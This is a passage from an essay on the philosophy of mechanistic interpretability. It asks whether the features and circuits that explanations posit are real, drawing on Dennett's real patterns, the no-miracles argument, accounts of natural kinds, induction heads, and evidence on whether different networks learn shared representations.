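Passing one check also doesn't guarantee passing the other. TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all the planted features in Korznikov and colleagues' easier test. Heap and colleagues used the same type of autoencoder in their main experiments, and scores were about as high for random networks as for trained ones.

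Random networks are also an easy test for a method to pass, because researchers rarely doubt that a trained network has learned something and are more likely to be wrong about what it has learned. Wu and colleagues tested the interventions behind the coset account on a network that had learned the task by another method. This more demanding check exposed an error that a comparison with random weights might well have missed.

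## Does predictive success show that the posited parts are real?

Suppose a method that has passed tests on planted and random networks produces an explanation of a network that nobody designed, and the explanation correctly predicts the network's behavior even on inputs that weren't used to develop it. We would naturally conclude that the features and circuits in the explanation exist, since otherwise the correct predictions would be a remarkable coincidence. The strength of this inference depends on what "exist" means, and Daniel Dennett sets a lower standard for existence than most philosophers do.

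### Patterns that save space

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs are real and begins with a simpler case. A program prints a frame of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. The program also changes some of the dots at random. Dennett printed six of these frames, ranging from almost perfect bars to what looks like pure noise.

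Describing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions often takes fewer. An efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions if one dot in a hundred is wrong, and about 730 if one in four is wrong. If half are wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so knowing about the bars doesn't help. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The pattern should also support prediction, so that someone who uses it to bet on the next dots does better than chance. Calling a frame "F" doesn't count as a short description, because a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long.

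His other example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each square of a grid is on or off, and at every tick its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. With two, it stays as it is; with three, it is on; with any other number, it is off. One arrangement of five "on" squares, the glider, reappears every four ticks one square further along a diagonal. To find out where a glider will be in 400 ticks, we could apply the rule to every square 400 times, or we could move the glider 100 squares along the diagonal. The shortcut works as long as nothing gets in the glider's way. Gliders are not part of the rule, but predicting with them saves so much calculation that Dennett thinks it reasonable to treat them as real.

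The same reasoning applies to the network that adds modulo 113. It produces about 1.44 million scores across all pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues' formula reproduces most of the variation in those scores with five frequencies and a weight for each, so it describes a real pattern by Dennett's standard.

The standard also suggests an answer to Franklin-Hall's question about who decides which groupings are simple. Sorting the network's neurons by frequency saves bits, while sorting them by position in the file doesn't. Once the data and the code are fixed, nobody decides how many bits a description saves. An alignment map that stores a separate answer for every swap is very long, and that length has to count against it. Description length may be a better guide to which maps to trust than a bare preference for simple ones, although it still depends on how one writes the map down.

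### Between Fodor and the instrumentalist

Dennett compared his view of beliefs with several others. For Jerry Fodor, beliefs are structures in the brain, written in an inner language, and everyday talk of beliefs works because it roughly describes them. Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the observer's interpretation. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete.

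Dennett calls his position "mild realism". We can predict that someone will duck when we throw a brick at them, without tracing any nerve signals, and such predictions succeed far too often to be a shared illusion. By contrast, he notes, nobody has ever become rich by betting on astrology. Mild realism goes further than instrumentalism because it explains why attributing beliefs to people helps us predict what they do, which is that their behaviour has a regularity these attributions capture. But it doesn't require a separate structure in the brain for each belief.

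Dennett made a further set of frames by scattering black dots most thickly around five centres, then repeatedly picking three neighbouring dots and giving all three the colour of the majority. The blurred clusters gradually sharpened into bars. Unlike the original program, this one had no instruction to print bars. Dennett thinks it can be sensible to describe both results as bars and ignore where they came from.

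Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network produces its outputs. A formula that compresses those outputs may describe a real pattern without describing any part of the network that produces them. If researchers apply the same compression standard to activations instead, the patterns they find are inside the network, but later layers may never use them.

### Does the pattern depend on who is looking?

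Dennett admits that the word "pattern" is tied to observers, since a pattern is something that somebody could recognise. He also allows that two people can find different patterns in the same data. Jones may use a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. Dennett counts both patterns as real if both predict better than chance. He even says that two accounts of a person's beliefs could predict equally well overall but disagree about an important decision, with no deeper fact to settle which is right.

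Critics object that this makes reality depend on the observer. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) argues that whether a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact, but that which description suits someone depends on their aims and on how much calculation they can do. He illustrates the trade-off with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each digit of the pattern and one for each digit it gets wrong.

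| Description | Length | Wrong digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "01" eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| "01101111" twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The string itself | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Both patterns have lower totals than the full string, although repeating "01101110" twice has a lower total still, at 8. Repeating "01" gets only 6 of the 16 digits right, which is worse than chance. It still beats the full string because the count leaves out the information needed to specify which digits are wrong. Including that information raises both patterns' totals to about 15, and adding the instruction to repeat would cancel the small saving that remains. With such a short string, the choice of code can determine whether there is a pattern at all. With millions of activations the choice matters much less, because switching from one general-purpose code to another changes the length of the shortest possible description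 by at most a fixed amount.

James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a definition of real patterns that did not depend on observers. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) sets out the definition they gave in 2007. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data in which someone found it. It must also have a description with less "logical depth" than the full data (roughly, one that takes less computation to unpack), and no other real pattern of lower depth may support the same predictions. It is enough that some physically possible device could make the predictions, even if nobody ever builds it. A pattern in a language model's activations could therefore be real even if it was too complicated for any human to follow.

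Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, adds the requirement that a real object show up in more than one way. Physicists accepted atoms when quite different experiments gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. The Game of Life can't illustrate this requirement, because the only way to detect a glider is to look at the grid. The frequencies in the addition network meet it reasonably well, since they appear in the weights, in the effects of ablation and in the course of training.

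McAllister thinks all these criteria fail. Any data set can be described as any pattern plus a remainder, so a pattern fails to project only relative to a limit on the size of the remainder, and people choose that limit. A pattern that compresses one data set well may compress another badly just because other causes have added more noise to the second. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are, because the world caused all the data and so must have caused every component.

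McAllister's best example is sea level, where a single set of measurements contains several patterns with different causes. The Earth's rotation makes the sea bulge at the equator, uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and tides and winds add smaller differences. This example counts against Ladyman and Ross if McAllister is right that their definition allows only one real pattern in each set of data.

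The general conclusion doesn't follow, though. A £7 restaurant bill can be written as £100 minus £93, but that doesn't mean anyone ordered £100 worth of food. Whatever caused the total need not have caused each term in every sum that equals it. McAllister also treats data as something scientists can only collect, but researchers can remove a proposed component from a network and see what happens. Removing five particular frequencies has an effect that removing an arbitrary pattern would not.

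### Patterns in language and patterns in the model

A recent dispute about linguistics concerns where such patterns are found. Linguists say, for example, that in "What did Mary buy?" the word "what" fills a gap after "buy". Futrell and Mahowald (2026) regard structures like this as real patterns in the behaviour of both people and language models. They argue that the patterns would be real even if no circuit in a brain or a network corresponded to them. Their paper, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replies to commentaries on their article *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*.

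In their commentary, *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman connect real patterns with "modal structure", which concerns what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Nefdt and Ladyman asked whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether Futrell and Mahowald had the idea backwards. Simple rules produce complicated patterns in the Game of Life, whereas in Futrell and Mahowald's picture of language a tidy theory sits on top of a messy mechanism.

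Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are the better comparison. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. That is a fair defence of Dennett's view, but it makes the view less useful to anyone who wants to know what is inside a language model. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt also focus on what language models capture, calling them good scientific models of some aspects of language in so far as they capture its modal structure.

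Raphaël Millière, another commentator, accepts the appeal to real patterns but thinks Futrell and Mahowald undersell interpretability. He expects it to test in detail "which algorithms statistical learners converge on to solve linguistic tasks". Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm but doubt the answers will be so clean, because networks spread their computations over many units and an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. They cite interventions that revealed shared structure between related constructions but did not identify an algorithm.

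If further interventions on a model found nothing inside it that tracked fillers and gaps, linguists could still use those terms to describe its sentences, but they would have to give up the claim that the model computes with them. Dennett's argument would still justify the description, but only evidence about the model's internals can support the claim about how it computes.

### The no-miracles argument, used twice

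Hilary Putnam offered a more ambitious argument from success. He held that unless realism is true, it would take a miracle for science to succeed as well as it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the reasoning as follows:

1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about things nobody had yet observed.
2. If the theories were very far from the truth, this success would be miraculous.
3. A straightforward explanation of success is better than a miraculous coincidence.
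4. So the best theories are approximately true, and the things they posit are real.

The conclusion contains two claims. The first is that successful theories are approximately true. For example, satellite navigation relies on relativity, and its success is a reason to think relativity is approximately true. The second is that the things successful theories posit exist, including things nobody has seen with the naked eye, such as electrons.

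Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to networks, and then to explanations of networks. A trained network plays a role like a theory's, because it condenses past data and predicts new data. They argue that its success would be a miracle unless its representations and computations at least roughly matched things and regularities in the world, so a successful network contains real structure. They call the ideal account of how that structure produces the network's behaviour the "ur-explanation".

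Researchers can't look up the ur-explanation, so they need a reason to think their own account resembles it. If their account predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm its description of what those activations represent, it would again be a miracle if the account were badly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that we should be "realists about features, as variables of computation" and that each ur-explanation is unique.

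The two uses of the argument are more independent than this order suggests. A network that detects fish by looking for fishermen's fingers represents fish poorly, but a researcher could still explain well how it works. The explanation's success would be evidence about the network, regardless of how accurately the network represents the world.

### Success without the expected structure

A network can succeed by memorising, without a general method. The network that adds modulo 113 got every training pair right long before it could add other pairs. The relevant test is therefore success on new inputs, though even that can mislead if the "new" questions appeared in a language model's training text.

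Training also explains a network's success without a miracle. Bas van Fraassen compared scientific theories to mice, which run from cats because mice that didn't run have left few descendants. Scientists likewise drop theories that predict badly, so we should expect the surviving theories to have predicted well. Training selects for success even more directly, by adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. But this selection explains only why the network fits its training data. A realist can still ask why the network keeps working on new data, and a good answer is that it matches some regularity in the world.

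The regularity may not correspond to any concept people already have. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that a classifier mislabelled them, for example by mistaking a dog for a cat. They labelled each altered picture with the classifier's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels looked wrong to humans, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs much better than chance, so the faint alterations must have contained cues that really do go with cats. This result is consistent with the premise that success requires real structure, even when people wouldn't recognise that structure.

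Predictive success also doesn't guarantee that the network represents the cause of what it predicts. Someone with only old records of water levels could fit waves to them and predict next year's tides very accurately. The strongest wave would usually have a period of about 12 hours and 25 minutes, which is half the time the moon takes to return to the same place in the sky. The predictions would succeed because the fitted waves match a real regularity, but nothing in the waves would represent the moon.

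Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel concluded in 2024 that if the standard no-miracles argument is sound, so is a version for AI systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A critic who rejects the standard argument can therefore reject both. Networks, unlike theories, don't assert anything, so calling a network "approximately true" has to mean that it represents something accurately, which it may do in some layers and not in others.

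### How often do false explanations succeed?

The best-known objection to the no-miracles argument is that it leaves out how rare true theories may be. Suppose that only 1% of the theories scientists might propose are true, that true theories always succeed and that false ones succeed 5% of the time. Of 10,000 theories, all 100 true ones succeed, and so do 495 of the 9,900 false ones. The probability that a successful theory is true is therefore 100/595, or about 17%. That is about seventeen times the original 1%, but the theory is still probably false.

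Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann accept this objection to arguments about a single theory, but reply that we can estimate the missing starting figure from a whole field's record. If false theories again succeed 5% of the time, we would expect 595 of a field's 10,000 theories to succeed if only 1% were true. If 2,000 succeed instead, about 1,579 of the 10,000 must be true, and the probability that a successful theory is true rises to about 0.79.

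The reply depends on having a record of failures as well as successes, which interpretability lacks because researchers seldom publish explanations that didn't work. It also depends on knowing how often false explanations succeed. Interpretability researchers can estimate this more easily than researchers in most sciences, because they can test explanations on networks with planted mechanisms and on random networks. In those experiments, false explanations passed some popular tests discouragingly often.

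Correctly predicting activations layer by layer would be strong evidence for an account if the tests at each layer were independent. A false account with a 5% chance of passing at each of three layers would then pass all three only once in 8,000 times, and success would raise the probability that the account is true from 1% to about 99%. But each layer computes its activations from the one before, so the tests are far from independent.

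Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example of an explanation that is faithful layer by layer, but later measurements contradicted the account's middle step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to establish this kind of faithfulness, and the example supports their warning.

### One ideal explanation?

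The claim of uniqueness has less support than the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to an appendix for the argument, but the appendix only states uniqueness as part of its conclusion. The no-miracles argument can't establish uniqueness, because it equally supports any two accounts that predict the same activations equally well. Thousands of accounts fitted one tiny XOR network, which suggests that this problem arises in practice.

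Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. They could reconcile the two claims by holding that there is one underlying explanation, which different people need summarized in different ways. This works only if something determines how detailed the underlying explanation is. A complete record of every multiplication is unique, but they regard it as trivial and unhelpful. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and there are usually several ways to choose what to omit. A realist can give up uniqueness without losing much, since two different summaries can both be accurate, as two maps of one city can.

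### The record of discarded theories

In 1981 Larry Laudan used the history of science to challenge the no-miracles argument. He argued that many theories that once succeeded posited things that don't exist, so by induction today's successful theories probably do too. Augustin Fresnel, for example, treated light as a wave in an invisible substance called the ether. Siméon Poisson pointed out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which Poisson thought was absurd. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Fresnel's theory had made a prediction striking enough to satisfy any realist, even though the ether doesn't exist.

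Interpretability already has some cases that support the pessimist, including the clock account of the middle step in modular addition and the evidence for superposition that researchers have since withdrawn. But the field is too young to have much of a record in either direction. The pessimist's induction also needs a fair sample, because a list of famous failures doesn't show what share of successful theories turned out to be false.

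Realists usually answer that later theories keep the part of the old theory that produced its success. John Worrall argued in 1989 that the part of Fresnel's theory of light that survived was its structure. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects reappear in the later theory of electromagnetism, which doesn't need an ether. Similarly, the researchers who rejected the clock explanation of how networks do modular addition kept its first and last steps.

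This answer is easy to abuse, because anyone can wait to see which parts survive and then say those were the ones that mattered. In a network, researchers can do better by testing in advance which parts of an explanation its predictions depend on. The scores for each answer gave little reason to believe that the network multiplies at the middle step, since averaging the two points could produce nearly the same scores.

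### From patterns to parts

Dennett's argument is persuasive about the pattern in a network's scores. If ten numbers and a formula reproduce most of 1.44 million scores, those scores have a pattern, and an instrumentalist who calls the formula a mere tool must still explain why such a short one works. The pattern would exist even if nobody had noticed it, which makes it real in the sense that realists care about. But the clock and pizza algorithms can produce the same broad pattern of scores, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other as an account of the network's parts.

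The no-miracles argument is supposed to provide that reason, but it does so only when a false account would have been unlikely to pass the same tests. The case for the frequencies is strong, because it would be an odd coincidence if the scores, the ablations and the course of training all fit frequencies that the network didn't use. The same researchers had much less evidence for the multiplication at the middle step, and it would not have been surprising if they were wrong about it.

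## Can parts of a network be natural kinds?

The evidence for the five frequencies comes from one network that adds modulo 113. Even if that evidence is strong, it doesn't show that the network belongs to a useful category, as a lump of copper does. A chemist who has tested a few lumps of copper knows how the next one will behave, and researchers who have taken a few networks apart would like to know the same about the next network.

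A mechanism can be real without belonging to any kind. Thompson's evolved chip may be an example, if no other circuit has worked the way it did. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, requires a kind to recur, which excludes causal structures that occur only once, such as the French Revolution, even though they are real. Chakravartty (2022) warns that every view of kinds is realist about something, and that philosophers often confuse that thing with the kind categories themselves. Someone can therefore believe that a particular attention head is real and still doubt that "induction head" is a natural kind.

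### Four accounts of natural kinds

A natural kind is a grouping that follows divisions in the world and so supports reliable generalisation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". If a sample is gold, we can infer that it dissolves in mercury and resists most acids, but we can infer very little about a shoe from the fact that it costs less than $100. Philosophers call categories that support such inferences, like "gold", projectible.

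Essentialists think the members of a natural kind share a set of properties that nothing else has, and that they couldn't belong to the kind without them. In stricter versions, these properties must also be microscopic and internal to the thing. Electrons fit this view well, since anything with a certain mass, charge and spin is an electron. It doesn't work well for species, because no set of genes or traits is found in every fruit fly of one species and in nothing else.

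Richard Boyd proposed a looser account for such cases, in which a natural kind is a homeostatic property cluster. This is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism maintains them. Members of the kind need only have most of the properties. A living cell is a good example because its parts regulate one another and so preserve its ability to grow, use energy and reproduce.

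Khalidi thinks even this is too narrow. Female and male animals differ in similar ways across many species, but no single mechanism maintains this cluster of properties. Chromosomes mainly control the difference in humans, while temperature often controls it in reptiles. Khalidi requires only that the properties be causally connected. On his account, a kind is a highly connected point in a recurring network of causes, where a few properties bring about many others.

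John Dupré's promiscuous realism is the most permissive of the four. In *Disorder* (2025), he holds that there are many overlapping ways to sort things, and that a category is real if it reflects properties its members really have. Carpenters use "cedar" for wood from a true cedar, a juniper and a cypress, all of which resist rot. Botanists separate the three trees, and neither group is wrong. Even biologists use over two dozen definitions of a species.

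### Which mechanisms are the same?

Boyd's account suggests a rule for improving a classification. Under this rule, we should split what doctors call schizophrenia into two disorders if two mechanisms produce it, and combine major and minor depression if one mechanism produces both. In 2009 Carl Craver objected that the rule works only if there is an objective way to tell whether two mechanisms are of the same kind. Onishi and Serpico divide his argument into three problems in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (2021).

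- *Boundaries.* Many factors influence what a mechanism does, and somebody has to decide which of them are parts of it.
- *Abstraction.* Two mechanisms can match in outline and differ in detail, so whether they are the same depends on how much detail one includes.
- *No one-to-one match.* People can acquire HIV in several ways and develop the same condition, while syphilis can lead to different late-stage disorders. Someone interested in prevention may sort cases by their origins, and someone interested in treatment by what is now happening in the body.

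Craver argued that human interests have to settle the matter in each case. Counting only differences that have an effect doesn't help, because any difference we can detect has some effect, and whether an effect is too small to matter depends on what we want to know. Including every detail doesn't help either. Benjamin Jantzen observed that hardly any two mechanisms would then match, so induction over such kinds would become trivial.

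Khalidi's version replaces mechanisms with networks of causes, but Onishi and Serpico argue that somebody still has to make the choices when drawing the network. Suppose one property produces an effect when combined with either of two others. A diagram can show this as one point or two, so the number of kinds may change even though nothing in the world has. Matthew Slater avoids the difficulty by leaving causes out and counting any sufficiently stable cluster as a kind. Onishi and Serpico reply that scientists sometimes trust an inference because they know about the process behind it, and that stability alone wouldn't justify that trust.

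Others accept that classification involves choices but still appeal to mechanisms. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that diseases have mechanisms that hold their symptoms and responses to treatment together, and that we can say so despite the objections. Khalidi points out that classifications can cut across one another. A honeybee larva belongs with adult honeybees in one scheme and with lobster larvae in another, and both schemes support predictions. A biologist's interests determine which scheme to use, but larvae are good at finding food regardless of those interests.

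Craver's argument is convincing against anyone who expects a single list of kinds, but much less so against the claim that a particular grouping reflects real similarities. Onishi and Serpico are right, though, that calling all such groupings equally natural overlooks how some support far more predictions than others. For neural networks, this means asking which predictions a category supports, and about which networks.

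### Man-made natural kinds

The "natural" in "natural kind" describes how things are grouped, not where they came from, so the fact that a trained network is an artefact does not by itself rule out natural kinds among its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind can have man-made members, such as synthetic vitamin C. It is disputed whether a kind can be natural if all its members are artificial. The element rutherfordium seems a good candidate, while the status of bismuth germanate, a compound used in particle detectors, is less clear.

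*Artefact Kinds Need Not Be Kinds of Artefacts* argues that being an artefact and belonging to an artefact kind are independent. This distinction fits networks well. Designers defined what an attention head is, so they could hardly be badly wrong about it. Researchers found induction heads before anyone had defined them, and can be wrong about how they work or whether they form one group. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as a natural science of artificial objects, which would make little sense if man-made things could belong only to kinds their makers had defined.

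The accounts of Boyd and Khalidi suggest three questions to ask about a part of a network:

1. Does it have several properties that tend to occur together, beyond those used to define it?
2. Does something in training produce the cluster and keep it together?
3. Does the category support correct predictions about networks that nobody has examined?

### Induction heads

Induction heads are a convenient case because the architecture separates attention heads from one another. "Feature" would be harder to test because researchers use the word for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes.

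Continuing the repeated text about the cat usually takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds to each position a record of the word before it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", the induction head in the later layer picks out the position whose record matches the current word, which is the position of "sat".

If the current word is at position i, the head looks for an earlier position j where

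word(j − 1) = word(i)

and then promotes word(j).

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 language models. They identified induction heads by how they behave on a repeated string of random words. The heads attend to the word that came next the last time and raise its probability. Some of these heads also did things that aren't part of this definition. For example, while a large model was processing a French sentence, a few of its induction heads attended to the corresponding place in the English version. This is some evidence of a cluster of properties, although most induction heads may not have these further abilities.

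On the second question, the heads appeared in a fairly narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The heads probably form because real text repeats itself, and a head that exploits repetition lowers the error. Stephanie Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that small transformers learned to use examples in their input only when the training data had suitable statistics, such as items that occurred in bursts.

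The best evidence that training maintains the cluster came two years later. Curt Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models of different sizes through training and found that components such as induction heads appeared after similar amounts of text in each. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took it over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. That resembles Boyd's homeostasis, but it shows what training preserves without fully explaining how. Simon and colleagues think it is still largely an open question how and why mechanisms form.

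An ordinary one-layer model can't build the two-step mechanism and doesn't improve suddenly. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could compare the current word with the word before each earlier position. As they predicted, one-layer models then formed induction heads and improved suddenly, and two-layer models did both earlier than usual. In small models, removing the heads also removed much of the ability to learn from earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the sudden improvement.

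One extrapolation to larger models has since failed, at least in part. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads in twelve models with "function vector" heads, which carry information about what task a set of examples illustrates. Performance on tasks with a few worked examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Olsson and colleagues had measured something different, namely how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. Induction heads recurred in the larger models as expected, but they contributed less to learning from worked examples than researchers had hoped.

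Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training. Researchers can say that such a head changed from one kind to another, or that it passed through a stage of a single kind, without disagreeing about the head itself. Khalidi's example of larvae raises the same sort of question.

A further finding, by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues in 2025, is a reason to split the category. They distinguished heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy whole words or concepts. The first group matters for repeating nonsense exactly, and the second for translating a word. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Neuroscientists divided memory by similar reasoning. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* recounts the case of H. M., whose surgeons removed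 his hippocampus on both sides to treat epilepsy. Studies of which abilities he had kept and lost helped persuade researchers that declarative memory, for facts and events, is separate from procedural memory, for skills.

Craver's other choices also arise here. The earlier head that records the preceding word is necessary for the usual mechanism but may serve other purposes, so one can count it as either a part of the mechanism or a background condition. A model can also continue repeated text by a different route, finding the position of the first "cat" and then moving one place along. Both routes involve induction heads under the definition by behaviour, but they belong to two kinds under a definition by mechanism.

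Even so, induction heads do well on all three questions. Someone who trains another transformer with several layers on ordinary text can expect to find them, predict roughly when they will form, and test for them. Few other parts of language models support as many predictions.

### Do all networks learn the same parts?

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, a much wider claim that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had found curve detectors and units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture in several image classifiers with different architectures. They suggested that if the hypothesis were true, researchers might one day compile something like a periodic table of visual features. They also called the hypothesis their most speculative claim, because the evidence was a handful of examples.

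Later results were mixed. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that only 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts across the models. The low figure may mean that single neurons are a poor unit of comparison. The networks that do modular addition share a general approach but use different frequencies, so whether they support universality depends on how detailed the comparison is.

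In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a still more ambitious view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. On this view, networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real objects. Pictures and texts would be like the shadows, and large networks would be recovering the reality behind them.

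Their measure compares neighbours. Take a set of captioned pictures, give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, and find the k items that each model represents as most similar to item i. Then

alignment = average over all i of (number of neighbours in common ÷ k)

If four of the image model's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a beagle are also among the language model's ten nearest neighbours for its caption, that item scores 0.4. The measure uses only the similarities inside each model, so it needs no map from one model to the other.

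Better language models were more closely aligned with image models, as the hypothesis predicts, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. With ten neighbours and about a thousand items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Even the best pairs, though far above chance, therefore disagreed about more than eight neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

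A 2025 experiment by Rishi Jha and colleagues supports a strong form of the hypothesis for text. They trained a translator between the representations of different text models without showing it any matching pairs. It relied on the overall arrangement of each set, as one might match two unlabelled maps of the same city by the pattern of their streets. The translations were often very close to the second model's own representations, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. Such close matches would be hard to achieve if the arrangements had little in common.

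Fabian Gröger and colleagues raised a serious criticism of the wider evidence in 2026. Some measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. A wider network can score higher by chance, and a deeper one has more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, measured the similarity again and used the results as a baseline. Most of the convergence shown by measures of overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. This supports a more modest claim than the one Huh and colleagues made, though the remaining similarity still needs explaining.

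### A shared world or a shared origin

Christine Ladd-Franklin and Fabian Franklin argued in 1888 that when things share many properties, either a causal law connects the properties or the things have "a certain community of origin". Khalidi uses their distinction to separate two sources of similarity. Giraffes share long necks and patterned coats because they have common ancestors. Arctic cod and some Antarctic fish make similar antifreeze proteins from different genes because both groups live in freezing water.

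Networks might resemble one another because they arrived separately at the same solution, as with the antifreeze, or because they share an origin, as with the giraffes. Huh and colleagues favour the first explanation. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer solutions available, a larger network is more likely to find a good one, and a preference for simplicity narrows the choice further. If so, the resemblance comes mostly from the structure of the world. But the large models that researchers compare are often transformers trained by gradient descent on overlapping collections of web pages, which is closer to a shared origin. Even pictures and their captions aren't fully independent, because people wrote the captions while looking at the pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers' shared habits may contribute.

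Varying the architecture is one way to separate the explanations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how networks represent order, which they need in order to tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Their hypothesis was that a network combines each item with a position and adds up the results. In a very simple version, A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Then

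CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

Real networks use long lists of numbers for both items and positions, and they may stretch or rotate the result. McCoy and colleagues studied three quite different types of network trained to manipulate lists. They fitted a formula of this form to each network's representations, then replaced those representations with the formula's output. The networks behaved almost as before. The team also found the same sort of structure in seven large language models.

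Fitting a formula always risks imposing structure that the network lacks. The researchers reduced this risk by testing new combinations. A formula fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject still worked when "scientist" was the subject. The three types of network have little architecture in common, so the demands of the task explain their similarity better than their design does. However, the result concerns a general form of representation, which different networks could use with different positions or items.

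All these networks still learned by gradient descent. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produced the same image. Some had evolved on a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they found interesting, and others had learned by gradient descent to reproduce those pictures. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, changes to single weights tended to distort the picture in tangled ways. The task and output were the same, so the way of learning must have made the difference. A single image places few demands on a network, and the contrast might shrink with richer tasks, but the experiment shows that producing the right output doesn't guarantee a particular internal organisation.

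Parts that recur across networks because of shared data and design could still form a natural kind. Khalidi accepts kinds based on common origin, and biologists make reliable predictions about giraffes, which share an ancestry. But the reason the parts recur affects how widely we can generalize. If induction heads exist because transformers are trained on repetitive text, we should expect them in the next transformer, but not necessarily in a network with no attention. If they exist because any good predictor of repetitive text needs something that does their job, we should expect something to do that job even in networks without induction heads.

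### One mechanism in different materials

Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisation. One thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and another contains an electrical sensor. Both switch the heating on when the room is cold, so "thermostat" is a functional kind. Some philosophers conclude that such categories are too mixed to be natural kinds. Khalidi disagrees, because things made of different materials can have the same effects under the same conditions, and that is enough to support predictions.

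A functional category can still be too coarse. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same overall function, but they may compute those outputs by different methods. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a definition of equivalence that falls between identical weights and identical outputs. An interpretation is a description of the algorithm a network uses, and an implementation is any network the description fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

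The definition depends on what it takes for a description to fit. Where Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies, an unrestricted alignment map would make all algorithms for a task count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva therefore define an interpretation at a chosen level of abstraction, and they show that omitting the level leads to absurd results. Craver's abstraction problem applies to their definition too, but they state the choice of level openly.

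Nobody can list every implementation, so their test, called congruity, uses a sample. It doesn't require anyone to know what the algorithm is.

1. Take two networks, and make a variant of each by altering components that don't contribute to the task.
2. Check whether the first network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, where "close" means that a linear transformation turns one into the other with little error.
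3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat with new variants.

If the networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0.5 if its own variant is closer three-quarters of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer.

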